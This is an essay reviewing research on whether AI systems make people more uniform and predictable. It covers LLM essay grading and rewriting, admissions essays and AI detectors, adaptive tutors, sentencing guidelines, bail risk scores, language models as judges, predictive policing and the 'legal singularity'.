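Language models now do some of this marking, and they are less likely to give nonsense high marks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. GPT-4's marks for 300 English placement essays correlated moderately with human marks. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task gave exactly the same mark as a person 78% of the time, though it was too generous to weak essays. Ritsumeikan University in Japan, where several of the researchers work, already uses an AI system to process thousands of student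 essays a semester.

These graders can favour predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), cited by Inoshita and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to texts with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise in bits, so a text with 3 bits of surprise per word has a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Another study in Inoshita and colleagues' review found that language models tend to rate GPT-written text above human writing.

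A student whose marks depend on such a grader has a reason to write more predictable sentences, or to let an AI assistant write them. But these studies tested the graders and did not measure how students respond. The models tested are also several years old, and newer ones may have different biases.

### When AI rewrites student essays

Inoshita and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-5-mini rewrote each of 1,375 student essays in three ways. The essays came from a public dataset and were about either car-free cities or the US electoral college. With the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model to improve the essay. With a structural prompt, they asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically. With the last, they told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. They also had GPT-5-mini write 1,375 essays on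 the same topics without seeing any student's work.

GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays for overall quality and for five aspects of structure, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The measure of homogenisation is

1 − (variance of scores after rewriting) / (variance of scores before).

A value of 0.78 means that the variance fell by 78%, and a negative value means that the essays' scores became more varied. The table shows these results as changes in variance.

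| Aspect of structure | "Please improve" | Structural prompt | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how logically the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays converged most in cohesion. Before rewriting, the least cohesive third averaged 2.09 and the most cohesive third 3.49. After rewriting with the simplest prompt, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12. Overall quality rose from 2.69 out of 6 to between 4.23 and 4.74, depending on the prompt. On average, the rewritten essays were at least twice as close in structure to the essays GPT-5-mini wrote alone as to the students' originals.

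Cohesion scores measure how well an essay holds together, however, so a narrower spread of scores doesn't mean that the essays make the same points. If every student in a class learns to connect paragraphs well, the variance in cohesion will fall, but two essays could still both score 4 while taking opposite sides on the electoral college. The results are therefore weaker evidence about "student thinking" than the paper's title implies.

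The two vaguer prompts roughly halved the variance in depth of argument, while the structural prompt nearly doubled it. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and isn't inherent to it. They suggest that specific instructions make the model respond to what each student wrote.

A less encouraging explanation is that the additional variety came from the model. In the paper's own figures, the standard deviation for depth was 0.27 in the students' essays and 0.37 after the structural prompt, but it was already 0.35 in the essays that GPT-5-mini wrote without any student's work. A better test would be whether the students with the deepest arguments before the rewrite still had the deepest ones afterwards.

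The original essays were already conventional in structure. GPT-5 rated their originality, based on how far they departed from standard templates, at an average of only 1.51 out of 5. Rewriting raised the average slightly but narrowed the spread of scores, and the few most original essays lost much of their originality. Teaching to a template may have left less variety for AI to remove, although the experiment doesn't show why the students wrote this way.

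No students took part in the rewriting, so nobody could reject a suggestion. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a supervised experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the sessions allowed AI and gave students a ChatGPT account, and the other half banned AI.

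About 70% of students who were allowed to use AI did so, and the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose by 22 percentage points. Graders gave these students' essays higher marks, but the essays were no more alike than those written without AI. Their average cosine similarity, the measure of similar content used in the writing experiments described earlier, differed by only 0.003 from the control group's 0.788. When everyone wrote a second essay without AI a week later, there was again almost no difference in similarity.

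Contractor and Reyes suggest that the essay questions were open-ended enough to allow many different answers. I doubt this explains the result, because the short stories that became more alike in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were at least as open-ended. Two other features of the study seem more important. Every student had a link to the same introductory reading, so the control group's essays already had a lot in common. Students also used ChatGPT more for explanations than for drafting. Of those with access, 56% asked it to explain concepts and only 29% asked it to draft answers.

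### University admissions essays

Applicants writing a personal statement for a university have much more room for variety than students writing an essay on carbon capture, and they have a strong reason to seek help. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The words became more varied, but the ideas became less varied, both between sentences in the same essay and between essays. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their richer vocabulary.

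This need not conflict with *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), which reports that essays in applications to a selective American university converged in surface features of language after 2023. Each essay can use more varied words while the essays become more alike. Suppose one applicant's draft uses "helped" five times and another's uses "taught" five times. An AI assistant replaces four of the five uses in each with "supported", "guided", "assisted" and "mentored". Each essay now has five different verbs instead of one, but the two essays, which had no verbs in common before, now share four of the six verbs used across both.

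The finding about ideas also differs from Burtch's result for computer code, which became more alike in wording but not clearly in approach. One possible reason is that applicants, unlike Burtch's programmers, may ask a chatbot for the ideas themselves.

Comparing years can't on its own show that ChatGPT caused the change. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study by Moon and colleagues, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the effects of the pandemic. Another possible cause is the Supreme Court's decision in June 2023 to restrict the use of race in admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about. This matters because the effects were strongest among applicants from minorities. But the decision can't explain the results of the researchers' three controlled experiments, in which AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied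 ideas.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Although the programme prohibited AI, a detector classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle, and for 69% of international applicants. Essay quality had risen since ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity.

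Using AI doesn't seem to have helped applicants get in. After adjusting for hundreds of other facts about the applicants, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. Among essays of similar quality, the reduction was 2.6 points. Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain part of this. But in a separate exercise, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after adjustment for quality. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, they would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

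Isley and colleagues point out that AI weakens the link between an essay and the applicant's unaided writing ability. If a weak writer and a strong one both submit a polished essay, the university learns less about each of them. Homogenisation can therefore make people less legible to the institution trying to compare them, although Isley and colleagues did not measure whether essays became more alike.

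### Writing to avoid a detector

Detection software might push students away from the predictable wording that language models may reward when they mark essays. Many AI-writing detectors treat low perplexity, which means the wording is predictable, as a sign of machine writing. Students who face both detection and automated marking therefore have conflicting incentives.

AI detectors can mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text, because their smaller vocabularies make their word choices more predictable. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an earlier study in which detectors flagged over 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but less than 10% of essays by native speakers. Some newer detectors seem more accurate. Isley and colleagues found that the detector they used flagged almost no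 essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that it was more likely to misjudge international applicants.

AI detectors still give very different results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The same edits raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others.

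So a student who wants to avoid suspicion needs to know which detector her university uses before she can tell whether to make her prose plainer or more varied. Rarer words should help if the detector relies on perplexity, but they could hurt with another detector. These studies tested detectors on finished texts and did not track whether students changed their style, so they don't show whether detectors have made student prose plainer or more varied.

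Students who want to cheat may not need to change how they write. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to disguise it, reduced the detection rate to below 4%. A student who writes her own essay and uses AI only to correct the grammar may be more likely to be accused of cheating than one who disguises an essay written by a chatbot.

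Both that paper and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) therefore recommend looking at how the student produced the work, through evidence such as drafts, revision histories or keystroke logs. This would reduce the pressure to write in a particular style, but it would also make students more legible to the university, which would have a record of their false starts and deleted sentences as well as the finished essay.

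### Tutors that adapt

Adaptive tutoring software seems to be the clearest case of a machine tailoring teaching to each student. It estimates what each student has mastered and uses the estimate to choose the next exercise. A student who struggles with fractions gets more practice before moving on than one who finds them easy.

Tutoring software can make students more or less alike, depending on whether it fixes the time they spend or the level they must reach. Suppose four students need two, three, five and eight hours to master fractions. In a four-hour course, two succeed and two fail. If the software instead keeps each student on fractions until she has mastered them, all four succeed, but they take different amounts of time. The uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen student has mastered fractions falls from 1 bit to zero, while the uncertainty about how long she spent rises from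 zero to 2 bits.

The same software could make students less alike if the school gave them all the same amount of time. In four hours, the fastest student could move on to algebra while the slowest was still halfway through fractions, although both would still be following the same syllabus.

A trial by Chung and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes cite, comes close to isolating the effect of adaptation. In a high school Python programming course, it compared an AI tutor that adapted the order and difficulty of exercises to each student with a version of the same tutor that gave everyone a fixed sequence. To find out whether adaptation makes students more alike, researchers would have to compare the spread of results in the two groups as well as the averages.

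Research on AI tutoring usually reports averages. Contractor and Reyes review six experiments that steered students to use the same AI tool in particular ways, for instance by giving hints instead of answers. In four of them, steering students towards working with the AI rather than having it do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two it made no clear difference. Average scores can rise whether students become more or less alike, so these results don't show which happened. A test on a fixed syllabus would also miss much of the variety that a tutor might encourage, such as a student spending a week on her own question about prime numbers.

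Their own trial is unusual because it measured both learning and similarity. AI access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on a test straight after the session, and the gain was still 3.9 points a week later. The essays were no more alike, so the trial is some evidence that students can learn more with AI without becoming more similar. But it tested an ordinary chatbot that students could ask anything. An adaptive tutor that chooses the exercises might affect them differently.

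How students used the chatbot also seems to matter. Those who had it do the work for them submitted much better essays, but when they worked without AI a week later, they no longer had that advantage. Only 9% of the students who used AI were in this group, and they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

### Risk and fairness

Some critics object to adaptive learning even when it raises test scores. *Infantilising education through risk-averse educational technologies of calculability* (2025) argues that AI-driven personalised learning encourages students to avoid risk, treats them as objects to be calculated, and denies them the chance to learn from the complexities of the real world. The essay draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that education should prepare people to take responsibility for the world.

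This could plausibly happen if the company behind a tutor judges it by how many exercises students complete correctly, because the software can then score well by offering problems they are already likely to solve. Students might succeed again and again and rarely get stuck. But a tutor judged by how much students improve could score better by giving them harder problems, so the objection applies to some objectives more than others. The essay is a policy critique and reports no experiment, but researchers could test its claim by giving students either an adaptive or a fixed-sequence tutor for a year, then letting them choose between an easy problem and one they might well fail.

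Defenders of common standards reply that schools need to be able to compare students in some respects to treat them fairly. Without a shared test, a university may judge applicants by the reputation of their schools. A state that doesn't test reading may not notice which children can't read. One of the main aims of No Child Left Behind was to reduce inequality between groups of pupils, and its maths gains were largest among Black and Hispanic pupils and those poor enough to qualify for free school lunches.

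*Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, also gives little support to the fear that accountability would make school joyless. It compared similar schools that faced different risks of failing under their states' rules, and found that pressure from the law had neutral or positive effects on how much pupils enjoyed learning and on their achievement in reading, maths and science.

The master's programme banned AI in admissions essays but did not systematically check for it, so an applicant's penalty depended partly on whether a reader happened to suspect it. Poorer applicants may lose most from this uneven enforcement. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* found that estimated AI use rose most among applicants from lower-income backgrounds, who may have had nobody else to help them with their writing. It also found that greater use went with a larger fall in predicted chance of admission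 for these applicants than for richer ones, even after adjusting for academic record and writing style.

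## Does automated law make judges and citizens more predictable?

People who say that automation will make law more predictable may mean the rules, the officials who apply them or the citizens who have to obey them, and any one of these can become more predictable without the others. For example, a driver who wants to know whether she will be fined for parking outside a shop needs a predictable rule and a warden who applies it predictably, but her own parking doesn't have to be predictable.

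Predictable rules are an old ideal. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules only work as law if they are general, public, clear and aimed at future conduct. They also mustn't contradict one another, demand the impossible or change too often, and officials have to follow them as published. Such rules let people plan. A woman who knows the rules on wills can leave her house to her daughter or to a charity. Her lawyer can predict how a court will treat the will without being able to predict whom she will name in it.

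It matters whether unpredictability comes from variation in each judge's own decisions or from differences between judges. Suppose a courthouse has two bail judges, one who releases everyone charged with shoplifting and one who releases no one. Each judge is perfectly predictable, but a defendant charged with shoplifting who doesn't yet know which judge she will face has a full bit of uncertainty about the result.

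### Sentencing guidelines before and after Booker

The US federal courts tried to reduce differences between judges decades before anyone tested a language model as a judge. In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, Yang (2013) describes a 1974 study which found that a defendant who got three years from one judge could have got twenty from another. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines. Under these, a judge gives the crime an offence level from 1 to 43, puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, and reads the sentencing range off a table. Level 20 with little or no criminal history gives 33 to 41 months.

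The guidelines also made cases more legible, because judges had to describe them in terms the table could use. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* reports that critics complained the system relied too heavily on things that are easy to count, such as the weight of drugs or the amount of money lost.

Judges became modestly more alike. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Yang matched over 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 with the judges who sentenced them. Many courthouses assign cases at random, so their judges get similar mixes of cases. Large differences in their average sentences therefore probably come from the judges themselves.

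| Period | Status of the guidelines | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in force for most cases | Expected gap between two judges | 4.9 months (17%) |
| 1988–93 | Mandatory | Expected gap between two judges | 3.9 months (11%) |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Mandatory | Harsh judge compared with average | 2.6 months |
| After *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | Advisory | Harsh judge compared with average | 5.3 months |

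The first two rows come from earlier research that Yang cites. The last two come from Yang's working paper and use a different measure, in which a harsh judge is one standard deviation above the average. The published version (Yang 2014, *New York University Law Review*) uses a smaller sample of almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that the differences doubled.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later looked at judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. Differences between judges' sentences grew more slowly after 2011, but those the Commission had reported earlier generally persisted. In Oklahoma City, however, the gap between judges shrank as sentences went from more than 7% below the guidelines in 2007–11 to more than 19% below in 2011–17, Law360 reports. Those judges seem to have moved away from the guidelines together, so officials can become more alike while following a rule less.

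Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the guidelines than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. The earlier judges may have stayed closer to the guidelines out of habit, although judges appointed in different years could differ for other reasons.

According to Yang, prosecutors appear to have adapted to the judges, choosing when to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence partly based on which judge had the case. A prosecutor who expects a lenient judge can use such a charge to limit the judge's discretion. Yang therefore warns that those who would take discretion away from judges may overlook how much of the disparity comes from prosecutors.

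### Advice that judges can ignore

The guidelines bound judges for almost two decades, but a risk score usually only advises them. Pretrial risk assessment software compares a defendant with many past cases and estimates how likely she is to miss her court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Most courts now use such tools, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American courts.

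Kentucky adopted risk assessment tools early, and in 2011 it made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more people. These changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits.

The law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac report that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. Judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, also departed from release recommendations as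 much as 66% of the time, according to a federal court finding cited in *Judging Risk*.

A judge who overrules the software two times out of three may still be predictable if she follows a rule of her own. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 Harris County magistrates between 2020 and 2025. They had already excluded the easy cases, in which magistrates agreed to release people without a hearing. In the rest, magistrates could demand a secured bond or grant a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. They granted a personal bond 17.5% of the time.

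For each magistrate, the researchers found every simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. They set aside the cases that none of these trees predicted correctly, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, trees no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Age mattered in the decisions of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants mattered in those of 19.

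Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases that no rule predicts before measuring how well rules predict the rest, which makes the magistrates look more regular than they are. A decision tree that gets 85% of the remaining 82% right accounts for about 70% of all the cases. To justify the removal, they checked 100 of the discarded cases by hand and attributed all of them to noise, such as forms with the wrong boxes ticked or arrests in other counties that were missing from the data.

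But their "noise" also includes details that came up only at the hearing. In one pair of cases, two men faced the same charge of family assault. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrates gave the first man a personal bond and refused one to the second. Nothing in the database distinguished these cases, but most people would want a judge to take the difference into account.

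In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. If each magistrate had refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random, two of them would have agreed 71% of the time. Actual agreement was lower, so either magistrates differ widely in how often they refuse, or the matched cases weren't a typical mix. The models of two magistrates, Judge 4 and Judge 9, gave different results in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. A young defendant's lawyer could therefore predict the outcome much better if she knew which magistrate would hear the case.

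### Similar-case systems in China

China's courts compare judges with their colleagues instead of predicting what defendants will do. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar earlier cases in some circumstances, such as when the law on a point is unclear. The aim is for similar cases to get similar judgments. In some courts, software also warns judges when their draft decisions differ greatly from other judges' decisions.

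According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), most research on predicting judgments shares this aim and treats variation between judges as a flaw that engineers should remove. The paper describes a way to measure this variation, in which researchers train one "virtual judge" on past cases from Beijing and another on cases from Shanghai, then see how much their decisions differ. They first tested the method on data with a known bias added, and the measured difference rose as it should.

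This shows how to detect inconsistency between regions, but not whether similar-case systems reduce it. Researchers would need to compare courts that got the software early with courts that got it later, and check for judges who use the search selectively. A judge who finds 30 earlier cases on each side can cite the 30 that support the outcome she prefers, so her decision will look consistent whichever way she rules.

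### Language models as judges

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. They collected about 50,000 decisions across six experiments with invented cases. The models' decisions varied far less than people's did.

The models were also more rigid than people, who weighed the legal rule against what seemed fair in the particular case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and those told to reach a just outcome disregarded the law. Asking them for reasons made little difference. A court system that relied on such a model could be extremely consistent, but whoever wrote its instructions could change thousands of decisions with one sentence.

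Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found the same formalism when they gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment involves an appeal in a war crimes case, and varies between participants whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas the defendant's qualities swayed the human judges at the margins, as Posner explains in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

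According to a Washington Post comment that the Law School reproduces, this could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. The experiment can't settle which, because that depends on whether judges should take sympathy into account. Both studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may behave differently.

Making decisions more consistent can make more of them wrong. Suppose 20 judges would split 12 to 8 on a new legal question, and a model always gives the majority's answer. For the person in court, uncertainty about the outcome falls from 0.97 bits to zero. But if the majority is wrong, all 20 decisions are now wrong instead of 12. This risk of algorithmic monoculture is a particular concern for courts because higher courts often take up a question when lower courts disagree about it, and the model would remove that disagreement.

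Researchers can rarely tell whether a legal decision was right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) avoided this problem by using real contracts. They removed a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict the missing term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and models with different training and prompts kept giving the same answer.

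The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. A court that filled gaps with these models would sometimes impose an ordinary deal on people who had wanted an unusual one. It would do this less often than a court that relied on lawyers, because every human group did worse on the unusual deals.

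How much a model reduces disagreement in real litigation will depend on who chooses it. Arbel and Hoffman cite an article in which Jonathan Choi argues that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Each side's lawyer could therefore try different prompts and models until she got an answer that favoured her client. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties agree in advance which model to use, just as many already choose in their contracts which country's law applies.

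These experiments replace the judge with a model, so they don't test how a judge decides after reading a model's draft. Kentucky's judges mostly ignored a score, but a draft judgment may be harder to ignore because it saves them work. McBride argues in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that a system that writes the first draft is bound to have some effect on the final document.

### France's limit on profiling judges

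The same techniques that predict cases can also profile the judges who decide them. In an experiment described in *The Judge Variable*, researchers gave a model only the surnames of the judges in each case. It predicted decisions well enough for them to conclude that the composition of the court strongly influenced its decisions.

In 2019 France made some of this profiling a crime. Article 33 of its justice reform law forbids reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The law still allows predictions of how a case will end, as long as they aren't based on the judge's identity.

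France's Constitutional Council upheld the restriction. It accepted that profiles could be used to pressure judges or pick a favourable court, and so distort the justice system. Yang's findings suggest that this worry is realistic, because American prosecutors seem to have adjusted their charges to the judge even without software.

The restriction makes judges' behaviour harder for outsiders to study, but no more or less predictable. Two French judges who treat shoplifters differently can go on doing so, but outsiders will find it harder to prove. In the United States, TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares named judges in the same courthouse, a kind of comparison the French law forbids. Yang reports that an earlier TRAC study covered over 800 federal judges and found significant, unexplained differences in more than half of the courthouses.

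Experienced local lawyers already know which judges are strict. A ban on publishing comparisons therefore mainly keeps this information from people without local experience, and a defendant with an inexperienced lawyer may be worse off. France could have allowed researchers to publish results under code numbers, as Manchanda and colleagues did in Texas. That would show how much judges differ without exposing any of them to pressure, though it wouldn't help a defendant who wanted to know about her own judge.

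### Does automated enforcement change what citizens do?

A speed camera changes how people drive, but only near the camera and for a few seconds. Drivers brake as they approach it, so their speeds bunch together just below the limit, and many speed up again once they have passed. A researcher who had only the camera's records would think their driving was very regular.

Changing what people do everywhere usually takes a stronger measure. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, compares a concrete speed bump with a device that automatically keeps a car within the limit. A driver can still race over the bump and wreck her suspension, but with the device she can't speed even if she wants to. Her speed becomes much easier to predict, but we can no longer learn anything about her from it. If the device is removed, she may drive as she did before.

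Günther's argument is conceptual and he gives no measurements of conduct, but he mentions a historical case in which law seems to have made lives more alike. Following the philosophers Michel Foucault and François Ewald, he argues that social security law encouraged a standard career and pension history, built around a white male breadwinner with a small family. No software was involved, but people had a reason to live in the way the rules rewarded.

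Some automated systems penalise people for irregular lives without making those lives more regular. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) cites the court cases and public inquiry over Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging turns this into 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, so she seems to have been working while she claimed. The scheme, which was unlawful, worked best for people whose pay never changed. A casual worker could hardly make her hours regular to suit it, because her employer set them.

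The evidence that risk scores change people's behaviour is also weak. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both rose in Kentucky. But judges had released more people, at least for a while, so both could have risen even if the scores didn't change how any defendant behaved.

Automation could also make the rules harder for citizens to predict. Günther discusses the "micro-directive", which Casey and Niblett described in 2017. Software would calculate a speed limit for each driver at each moment, instead of one limit for the whole road. Their example is 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit is always exact, but the driver can't know it when she sets off. She would have to rely on a device to show her the limit, which might change by 3:28. Fuller wanted rules that people could learn in advance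 and that didn't change too often, and a micro-directive meets neither condition.

### Crime forecasts that confirm themselves

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. The forecasts can look accurate even if nobody's behaviour has changed, because the patrols add to the crime records for those places. This is a special case of the self-fulfilling predictions that recommenders make.

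Suppose a town has two districts with the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrols, and each records four crimes a week wherever it goes. For historical reasons, six patrols start in the north and four in the south, so they record 24 crimes in the north and 16 in the south. The software then forecasts that 60% of crime will be in the north. If the police divide their patrols in proportion to the forecast, they send six north again and record another 24 crimes there. The forecast matches the recorded crime every week, even though only half of the actual crime is in the north.

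The problem gets worse if the police send every patrol to the district with the higher forecast. They then record 40 crimes in the north and none in the south, and the software estimates that all the crime is in the north.

Reports from residents can correct this. Suppose residents of each district also report 20 crimes a week. With six patrols, the north has 44 of the 80 recorded crimes, or 55%. The police adjust their patrols to match, and the north's share falls to 52.5% the next week, with the error halving each week.

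| Where the records come from | Patrols in proportion to the forecast | All patrols to the top district |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | North's share stays at 60% | North's share goes to 100% |
| Patrols and residents | North's share falls towards 50% | North's share stays at 75% |

The correction works only if the police don't put all their patrols in one place and residents of both districts are equally willing to call them. It helps less with drug offences, which seldom have a victim who would report them. Patrols may also deter crime. If they deterred enough of it, the records would show less crime in the north, and the forecast would have made itself less accurate.

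The records can also affect decisions in court. If two men carry the same amount of cannabis, the one who lives where the police patrol is more likely to have a criminal record. A bail tool that counts previous arrests will then give him the higher score. He looks different from the other man in the records, and more predictable, even though they behaved the same way.

### The legal singularity

Some lawyers think that prediction could eventually eliminate legal uncertainty. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie make the fullest case for this in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They look forward to "functional completeness", when practically any legal question will have an immediate and just answer. Markou, a critic, reconstructs their case in detail.

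Aidid and Alarie's argument starts from real problems. Legal advice is expensive, courts are slow, and different courts treat similar cases differently. Uncertainty favours the rich, who can afford to exploit it. A tenant who can't predict whether she would win may give in to a landlord who can pay for a trial. If software could reliably predict the outcome, she would be in a much stronger position. Aidid and Alarie think such software is feasible, and cite their own models, which predict outcomes in one area of American tax law with over 90% accuracy.

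Some critics of Aidid and Alarie agree with them that people need to be able to anticipate the law. COHUBICOL, a research project led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, studies what happens to law when software takes over from text. McBride, writing for the project, quotes Hildebrandt's view that people can't act freely, or be held to account, unless they can foresee the effects of what they do. She disagrees with Aidid and Alarie about whether this requires legal questions to have only one possible answer.

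Hildebrandt argues that the ambiguity of written law helps protect people. Words such as "reasonable" can have more than one meaning, so a tenant can argue that a court has misread the law, and a judge has to give reasons for rejecting her argument. A statistical prediction, for example that tenants like her lose 90% of the time, gives her nothing comparable to dispute because it includes no reason why she ought to lose.

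Aidid and Alarie reply that critics of this kind romanticise complexity and turn the lawyers who can decipher it into an elite. They add that human legal reasoning has its own predictable injustices, especially for women and people of colour. In their view, computational law uses established rules and facts, just as traditional law does.

Markou bases his objection on how law changes. Courts apply old cases, but they sometimes also extend them to new facts, and in doing so break with them. He quotes Reuben Binns, who points out that a new precedent can overrule old ones, while new data in machine learning only adds to the existing data. If the highest court decided that 1,000 earlier cases were all wrong, its decision would settle the matter for judges immediately, but a model trained on all 1,001 cases would still have a thousand examples of the old rule and only one of the new.

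Engineers can fix this problem, for instance by discarding the old cases or giving a language model the new judgment. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in Posner and Saran's experiment, although Katz and Zamir found that giving models precedents had little effect. But these fixes work only after the highest court has ruled, and it can't rule until somebody brings it a case. If software gives every tenant with a new argument a 5% chance of winning, few will pay for a trial. One in twenty might have won and changed the law for later tenants. The forecast would still look accurate, because few of the cases that could have proved it wrong would reach a court.

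Markou also doubts that the singularity would remove discretion. He argues that it would move discretion to the people who choose the training data, features and thresholds. Under the federal guidelines, discretion moved to prosecutors in a similar way, on a smaller scale, because their choice of charge largely determined the sentence. But prosecutors have to bring charges in open court, where a defence lawyer can challenge them, while a company doesn't have to tell the people affected what thresholds its software uses.

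He concludes that such a system would no longer be law, even if it kept the vocabulary of rules and reasons. That depends on how one defines law, and a tenant who gets a correct, free answer in ten seconds may not care. She would care if the answer was wrong and she had no way to contest it. A legal system could give her both a quick answer and a way to contest it, by offering the forecast as advice and keeping a judge who is free to depart from it. Kentucky's judges had that freedom and used it most of the time, which is why the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose so little.

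## Have people in fact become easier to predict?

Showing that people have become easier to predict requires measurements from at least two dates. Most researchers who measure predictability do so only once, over a few weeks or months. *Patterns, entropy, and predictability of human mobility and life* (2012), a study of smartphone users, listed how predictability changes over a person's life among its open questions. The best-known measurements still give only the level of predictability in one period. Those levels are useful, though, because some are high in settings where a recommender need not be the cause.

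### From uncertainty to a limit on accuracy

Many of these studies estimate the entropy of a person's choices, then convert it into an upper limit on how often any method could guess the next one. The conversion uses Fano's inequality. Suppose a woman has N options and the best possible method guesses correctly with probability Π. Whether the guess is right is uncertain, and that uncertainty is worth

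H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

bits. When the guess is wrong, which happens 1 − Π of the time, we also don't know which of the other N − 1 options she chose. That is worth at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Her entropy, S, therefore can't be more than the two together:

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The right-hand side gets smaller as the method gets more accurate, so a high entropy rules out a very accurate method. If she moves among 64 places with an entropy of 0.8 bits, no method can be right 99% of the time, because that would leave at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty. At 93% accuracy, the first term is 0.37 bits and the second is 7% of 5.98, or 0.42 bits. The total is about 0.8 bits, so the limit is about 93%.

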